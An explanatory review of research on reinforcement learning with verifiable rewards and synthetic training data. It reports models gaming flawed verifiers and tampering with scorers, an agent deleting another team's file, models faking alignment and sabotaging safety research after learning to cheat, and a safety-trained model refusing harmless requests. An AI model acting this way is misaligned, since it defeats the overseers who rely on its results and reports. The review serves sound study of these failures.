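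In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, the common RLVR method. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to match, and a calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward for correctness is highest when the model puts all its probability on one right answer. The certainty this encourages can carry over to problems the model gets wrong.

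Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and used the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p*². For example, a model that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

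One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and sometimes removed the passages needed to answer. It then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets the model had not been trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
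|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, ordinary RLVR reduced the calibration error, mainly because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. On the unfamiliar datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse. The confidence reward improved calibration in both cases, but calibration was near-perfect only on HotpotQA.

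Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated. Ma and colleagues prove that, when a model is overconfident, changes that increase accuracy tend to conflict with changes that improve calibration. In their experiments, Damani and colleagues' reward did reduce accuracy. The two proofs are compatible because the first describes the best possible result of training and the second describes the steps towards it. Ma and colleagues avoided the conflict by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. On mathematics, this matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced the calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also warns that training for calibration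 alone may reduce accuracy.

### How much to pay for "I don't know"

A reward for abstaining can be too high. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a small model that got 70.1% of grade-school mathematics problems right when it answered. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, attempting a problem earns about 0.70 on average. A reward of 0.80 for "I don't know" would make abstaining the better choice even on problems the model can usually solve. In seven experimental conditions, including this one, no run collapsed when an attempt earned a higher average reward than the response that needed no proof.

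In another experiment, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. When the reward for an unproved "yes" was too high, the model learned to answer "yes" even when that was false. A simple classifier could still identify the right answer from the network's internal activity, so the false answers came from the reward and not from missing knowledge.

Even a modest reward for abstaining can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) examines the scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On a hard problem, every attempt in a group may be either wrong or an abstention, and GRPO then always favours abstaining. Once every attempt abstains, the model learns nothing more from that problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that moderate rewards for abstaining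 reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but also made it decline many questions it could have answered. It attempted only 43.6% of the questions answerable from the available information, while models without such fine-tuning attempted at least 78.7%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning moved models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

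The right balance depends on how serious an error would be, so a user might want to set it for each question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt, using the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier attempt had failed because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, that division cancels the size of the penalty, so losing 9 points has the same effect as losing 1. The new method removes the division and gradually scales down the rewards for high targets to keep training stable.

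As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

The method helped much less with obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a 30-billion-parameter version answered only 8.3% of questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was about 37 percentage points below the target on average, almost the same shortfall as with ordinary RLVR. It probably gave fewer wrong answers, since its overall score improved, but it remained poor at telling which of its answers were right. He and colleagues attribute errors on such questions mostly to missing knowledge, which rewarding abstention doesn't supply.

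## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

If a verifier accepts a wrong answer during training, the model becomes more likely to give that answer again and be rewarded again. This can lead to reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The term doesn't imply that the model means to deceive anyone. Rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm, because it only withholds a reward that the model should have received.

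### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Suppose a model works on word problems like the balloon one. When it reasons a problem through, it gets the right answer half the time. It can also take a shortcut that gives a wrong answer but always passes because of a flaw in the checker.

In a group of eight attempts, say two use the shortcut, three reason to the right answer and three reason to a wrong one. Five attempts pass. Under GRPO, each pass has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure −1.29. The shortcut earns 0.77 every time, while the reasoned attempts average −0.26. Training therefore moves the model towards the shortcut. If its reasoning doesn't improve in the meantime, the rates change like this:

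| Attempts using the shortcut | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 45% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

A single test at the start would overstate the model's accuracy by 10 points. By the last row, the overstatement is 90 points, and a developer who watched only the reward would have seen what looked like steady progress.

In practice, training also strengthens the right solutions, so the outcome depends on which grows faster. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write *p* for the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and *q* for the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of correct attempts is *p*(1 − *q*), and its rate of change is

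(1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*) − *p* × (rate of change of *q*).

Correctness falls when the second term is larger than the first. Between the second and third rows of the table, acceptance rises from 62.5% to 75%. Had *q* stayed at 40%, correctness would have risen to 45%. But *q* rises to 67%, so correctness falls to 25%.

Moya and colleagues identify two factors that affect *q*. First, accepted errors influence the model in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so their influence grows as they become more common. Second, an update that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, or it may suppress them. In simulations of simple choice problems, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

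### Random errors and how to correct for them

The shortcut is dangerous because it passes reliably. If a verifier's mistakes are random, no particular wrong answer keeps earning a reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat such a verifier as a noisy channel with two error rates: ρ₀, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and ρ₁, the share of right answers it rejects. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let V be the verdict. The average verdict is then

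E[V | R] = ρ₀(1 − R) + (1 − ρ₁)R = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R.

Solving for R gives a corrected reward,

(V − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

whose average is exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With ρ₀ = 10% and ρ₁ = 20%, a pass earns 1.29 and a failure −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time and so averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

GRPO would normally cancel this correction, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction later in the calculation. The corrected reward varies more as the sum of the two error rates approaches 100%, and false acceptances are hard to count. Their second method needs only ρ₁, the false rejection rate. It weights a pass by ρ₁ and a failure by ρ₁ − 1. These weights average to zero for right answers and to a negative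 number for wrong ones, so the model learns by making wrong answers less likely.

The team tested both methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with simulated errors that depended partly on how the answer was formatted. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the corrected reward and 31.9% with the second method. The gains were smaller with a real checker, which compared final answers using fixed rules. To estimate ρ₁, the team had a small model recheck some of the rejected answers. Across four models, the second method then scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than training on the checker's verdicts alone.

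Even without correction, models can often learn from very noisy verdicts. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. This is because right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones as long as the factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is positive, so the noise mainly slows learning. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

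False rejections are common. One audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected found that 38.5% were correct, mostly with unexpected wording, formatting or notation. In the same study, correcting these errors raised a trained model's score from 51.8% to 54.5%. Models can also adapt to a checker's quirks. When one checker wrongly rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

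Neither of Cai and colleagues' methods is designed to handle a shortcut that reliably fools the verifier, and *Checking the Checkers* found no test of either method against such a shortcut. The example above suggests that the corrected reward could make the problem worse, because a shortcut that always passes would earn 1.29 every time, more than the average of 1 that a right answer earns.

### Errors that a model can repeat

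*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the harm from a verifier's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and repeat it. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the advantage was too small. Model judges can have similar weaknesses without anyone planting them. In one training run, 94% of the outputs became a stock opening phrase with no answer after it.

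In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler case. Their puzzles describe several trains, some heading east and some west, and ask for a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule. To catch this, Helff and colleagues checked each answer again on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed, which makes a list of names fail while a real rule still works.

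They then trained two copies of the same model with the reinforcement learning recipe from Olmo 3, changing only the checker. With the usual checker, a gap between reward and real rule-finding appeared partway through training and kept growing. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the weak checker caused the shortcuts, though only for one kind of puzzle.

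Shortcuts were also more common where honest reasoning was harder. Together, the released models that the team tested took 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Weak tests did much less damage to programming models in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang fixed the comparison and its margin before the results existed.

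The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test sets. Yet on unseen tasks, models trained with the larger test sets led by only 0.20 points, and the data made a lead above 0.75 points unlikely. Some of the extra reward did go to incorrect programs. An audit found that 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the additional tests.

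Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests. False acceptances did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. On the task with the largest persistent problem, all 55 wrong programs were different. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, but larger models or longer training might not.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for the differing results in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. This kept the false-acceptance rate the same in every condition, and they varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong.

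When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the share of these wrong answers fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share was 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, the network becomes less likely to give that answer on others. This does not happen with a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on every problem.

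The increase from 13% to 16% was within the variation between runs, but with larger training steps the shared error grew sharply in all ten runs. Listing trains by name works on every puzzle in Helff and colleagues' set, whereas most of Zhang's wrong programs were specific to one task. Li and colleagues' explanation fits both results, but they present it as a hypothesis and tested it only on a toy problem.

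### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that even records of every problem, attempt, verdict and internal quantity in a training run can't guarantee that developers will detect reward hacking. A verifier could give the same verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted answer is right and another where some are wrong. The training procedure would then receive the same numbers and produce the same records, so an alarm that relies on those records would go off equally often in both cases.

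Moya and colleagues prove that no method based only on the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of right answers. Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the verdicts don't show which ones. They would be the same if the right and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped, and an adjustment that reduced errors in one case would reduce right answers in the other.

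The proof concerns what someone can establish from the verdicts alone. A person who reads the attempts and can do the arithmetic will see that Jake did not bring 9 balloons, but they are using knowledge of what is correct that did not come from the verifier.

Moya and colleagues use such checks, which they call audits, to learn whether accepted answers are really right and to correct training. Making the audited errors less likely could also suppress right answers that resemble them, so the team removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because the correction then leaves that rate unaffected, any probability it takes from accepted wrong answers goes to accepted right ones. The correction still has to be strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward.

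To test this, the team used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a task of replacing digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a misleading hint whose last two digits were correct, so the verifier accepted the wrong answer if the model copied the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a mixture of right answers, wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and answers that it would reject.

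| Training | Correct on test problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, although almost all were wrong. The experiment shows that partial audits can work, but the team had deliberately taught the model the error, and the audits were always right. In a large training run, a quarter of all accepted answers would be far too many for people to check.

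### Cheating by deployed agents

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker that measures how often released models take shortcuts when working as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Shortcuts include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

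Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but it scored 11% on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark covered in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

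These rates do not show that training data or faulty verifiers are the cause. The models differ in size, training tasks, alignment training and much else, and nobody outside the companies can compare versions that differ only in their verifier. However, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says that models often learn reward hacking in training, and that cheating on small tasks points to larger problems where more is at stake.

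Cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some support to the view that training matters. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the cheating to training techniques, including alignment training. AISI also found that the models, when asked afterwards, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable check.

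### What each remedy needs

Every remedy for false acceptances needs some information about correctness that the original verifier lacks.

| Remedy | What it needs | How errors can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tests | Someone who can identify the cases that the present tests miss | The new tests miss other cases |
| Hidden tests | A separate standard that the model can't see or change | The model learns from its rewards what passes |
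| Audits | True verdicts on a sample of accepted answers | The sample misses a type of error |
| Several verifiers | Verifiers that make different mistakes | All of them make the same mistake |
| Formal specification | An exact and faithful statement of the task | The statement differs from what people meant |

Stronger tests are the most direct remedy, and developers can find out before training which tasks need them. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed additional ones. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts in training were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test sets would remove about half of the problem, according to *Checking the Checkers*. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier before training by feeding it many generated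 answers and looking for wrong ones that pass.

Closing loopholes can also reduce cheating by finished models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tool-use tasks with natural shortcuts. Hardening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. But model judges may need repeated repair. In one study, training judges to recognise known tricks prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it, but a new search found tricks that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

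Hidden tests make it harder for a model to tailor its answers to the check. The renaming check is a hidden test if the model can't predict the new names. But hidden tests may have to be used often. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that the faulty checker rewarded.

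Developers can audit a verifier with fewer known-correct verdicts if they choose carefully what to check. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which models trained on their own most common answers. Obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

**Several verifiers** help only if their errors differ. Two judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers will both accept only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors are identical. Judges built from language models often make the same mistakes, and one study found that nine leading ones were worth about two independent votes. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that a second judge or reward model also uses memory and computing time throughout training.

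Formal specifications rule out invalid proofs, but a person or a program still has to translate the task into one. One system took a model's most common answer to each problem, translated it into Lean, and rewarded the answer if it could prove the translated statement. One model trained this way averaged 35.4% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% when trained with reference answers. But only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. Lean had checked the proofs, so most of the errors presumably came from the translation.

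## Are models trained this way safer?

Verified data can be dangerous. An accurate recipe for a nerve agent would pass a check for truth but fail a check for harm. The forum page that answers the balloon problem with 9 is harmless, but it would fail the check for truth. In some fields, a verifier makes dangerous training easier. If a program can test whether an attack on a server succeeds, RLVR can teach a model to break into servers the same way it teaches arithmetic. In the Self-Improving Pretraining experiments, training for accuracy did not also make models safer.

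A model can be unsafe because it helps people do harm, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. It can also be misaligned, which means it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. Reducing one of these dangers may not reduce the other.

### The argument for control over the data

The 2024 forecast that models would come to learn largely from curated synthetic data included an argument that this would make them safer. Nobody knows everything in a web crawl, but developers can choose and inspect the text they generate. They could leave out dangerous knowledge and all examples of bad behaviour. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, could not draw out what the model never learned. Someone could still train the model on the missing material, but only if they already had it. Developers could also write many examples of the values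 they want a model to adopt. They could plant false details in the training text, such as a nonexistent software flaw, and test whether models try to exploit it.

The argument rests on several premises, none of which requires the text to be true:

- A model can't do what its training data left out.
- A model that has never seen bad behaviour is easier to keep safe.
- Examples of good behaviour have an effect that survives later training.
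- Developers can find out what a text will teach by inspecting it.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. A classifier scored each document for harm, and the team discarded those that scored above a threshold. They trained one model from scratch on the filtered text and another on the same number of unfiltered documents.

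Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% relative reduction that Chen and colleagues report. Filtering caused no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities, though the mathematics results were noisy. But the unfiltered model was not far above chance, so the experiment gives little indication of how well filtering would work on a model that knows much more about weapons.

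Chen and colleagues first compared classifiers on documents written by a model. A large model following written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines how many harmful documents a classifier catches with how many of the documents it flags are harmful). It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after a smaller, specially trained classifier. Filtering with both slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions, while filtering with the smaller classifier alone lowered it. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents used in the comparison.

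The researchers did not test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge, but they cite a study by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering made open models safer even after fine-tuning on harmful text.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried the same approach with hacking. It found material on cyberattacks in both the mid-training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and removed it, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro still outperformed the previous Kimi model.

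Moonshot deliberately kept general coding skills, which probably explains why so much of the hacking ability remained. Finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it. Leaving out text should work better for facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training, such as the details of a particular weapon. Kimi's weights are also public, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further. The forecast assumed that such a person would need to have the missing material already, but that is a weak barrier when the material came from public sources.

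### Learning from toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on corpora without toxic text produced less of it but were also worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality made models produce more toxic text, so cleaning a corpus does not always make the model safer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic text might help. They trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text (about 20 billion tokens), and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, as 0% to 25% of the total. Before any correction, the models trained with more 4chan text were more toxic.

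The team then used steering to make the models less toxic. They found directions in each model's internal activity that distinguish toxic text from other text, and pushed the activity away from toxicity while the model wrote. After steering, models trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic than models trained on none, and they lost less of their general ability. The benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text became too large.

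Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network must represent more concepts than it has separate directions, so rare concepts overlap with others. If a model has hardly seen toxic text, pushing it away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated abilities. With more examples, toxicity gets a clearer direction of its own, which developers can target. In a toy network, the overlap fell as they added examples of a rare pattern.

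The result is evidence against the idea that a model sheltered from harmful text is always easier to control, but it applies only to small models and to a style of writing. It doesn't justify including weapons recipes in training data, because a model that can recognise a recipe may also be able to provide it.

### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep a harmful subject and change how the text presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several measures:

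1. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by a GPT-4 model and used it to score web text for harm.
2. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsafe passages with added context and explanations of the risks. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
3. They turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and into educational material about ethics.
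4. They inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure steers it away from words that make the tag likely.

With these measures, the share of attacks that got harmful output from a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, but the model refused some harmless requests. Maini and colleagues report that tags introduced only in fine-tuning stopped working after further fine-tuning on harmless data, which supports their case for starting in pretraining.

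The classifier checks rewrites for harm but not for accuracy, so a safe rewrite can pass even if it is inaccurate. One of the paper's examples starts from the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a gentle conversation in which a child describes people hanging from trees, but the caption doesn't mention trees. Comparing the rewrite with the source document would have caught the invented detail.

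### Stories about well-behaved AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse and whether accounts of well-behaved AI make them behave better. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and mid-trained them on 50 billion more.

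The team trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about evil machines. This filtering took out about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two further models received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems faced with a high-stakes choice behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The events in them were invented, so nobody needed to check whether they were true.

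The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

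| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked in situations the documents had not covered. But a model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% baseline may reflect indifference or confusion more than a bad disposition. The test also measures which answer a model picks, not what it does when it has tools and a task to finish.

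All four models then went through the same post-training on conversations and preferred replies. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Adding these documents only in the final 1% of training before post-training was nearly as effective, so developers can get most of the benefit without starting from scratch. The approach lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Even the model trained on accounts of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, as with the 4chan text.

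OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training that included RLVR, which Tice and colleagues had not tried. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller.

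On more realistic tests, the good documents had no consistent advantage over the bad ones. In conversations, both models trained on documents did at least as well as the third, perhaps because any text about alignment made the subject more prominent. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so a complete programme might preserve more of that effect. Still, this is the more relevant experiment for current models, because developers now train them extensively with reinforcement learning.

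*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such documents could do harm. Models are good at recognising where a text came from, and nothing else in the corpus refers to the invented events. A capable model might therefore recognise the documents as fabricated and infer that its developers had tried to manipulate its beliefs. It might then adopt a role familiar from fiction, the rebel who discovers that the world is an illusion, and come to distrust and deceive its developers. The post instead recommends honest training data, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out principles without altering the model's beliefs about the world.

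Commenters replied that no experiment has shown this effect and that developers could tell the model what the documents are for. They also cited research in which the stated reliability of a source made little difference to what models learned from synthetic documents. The post's author accepts that the evidence is weak but points out that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, far fewer than the 11 billion that Tice and colleagues generated. For now, the argument is a reason to test larger models rather than evidence of harm.

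### Traits that a reader can't find in the text

Experiments on subliminal learning cast doubt on whether being able to inspect synthetic data is a great advantage. Cloud and colleagues coined the term for the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student model through text unrelated to the trait. In the best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

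In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a tendency to cheat can spread in the same way. In their test, a model plays a chess program that it can beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game. They then had it write 100,000 number sequences and trained students to match the probabilities it gave to its most likely next tokens. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

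The effect is stronger when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities, but it can occur with ordinary text alone. In another experiment, the team trained a teacher to count letters in words, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained only on the text of those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

The mechanism seems to depend on the student and teacher starting with the same parameters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a mathematical result showing that, in this case, a small enough training step on any text the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Removing suspicious words doesn't prevent this. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher's preference can also show up in the probabilities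 of related words, which a filter for the original word doesn't remove.

Filtering out unsafe actions may not help either. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined plans written by agents with unsafe habits, after a filter had removed the visible signs of those habits. The remaining plans contained less consequential actions than an ordinary model's plans, so a student model that copied them should have become more cautious, but the unsafe habits still transferred. The two sets of plans were easy to tell apart by style, since the unsafe agents' plans averaged 9 to 14 words and the ordinary model's about 65. Someone inspecting the plans could have noticed this difference, but it would not have shown them that the plans were dangerous.

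These findings matter for a generate-check-retrain loop because the generator and the model being trained usually start from the same model. If a model picks up a tendency to cheat in one round, its later solutions might pass that tendency on even when every answer is right. A program that compares final answers cannot detect this.

The effect may be fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained students with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on, but disappeared when they updated all of a student's parameters. Its strength also depended on the size of the add-on and on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Dubiński and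 colleagues published stronger results a few months later, but they also used LoRA, so their results don't show whether the effect occurs without it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer is much weaker between different models, and presents a change to training that suppresses it. A developer can reduce the risk by using a generator from another model family, but then has to trust a model that someone else trained.

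### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A faulty verifier can make a model unsafe even if every document in its pretraining corpus is harmless. For example, insecure code can pass every test of whether it works, so a verifier that runs only those tests could approve it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models began to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

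Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid found in 2025 that learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their method. The Anthropic team told a pretrained model about ways to fool the tests, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks. Models that learned to use the tricks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

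Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns to do so against its instructions, and the misconduct doesn't spread to other behavior.

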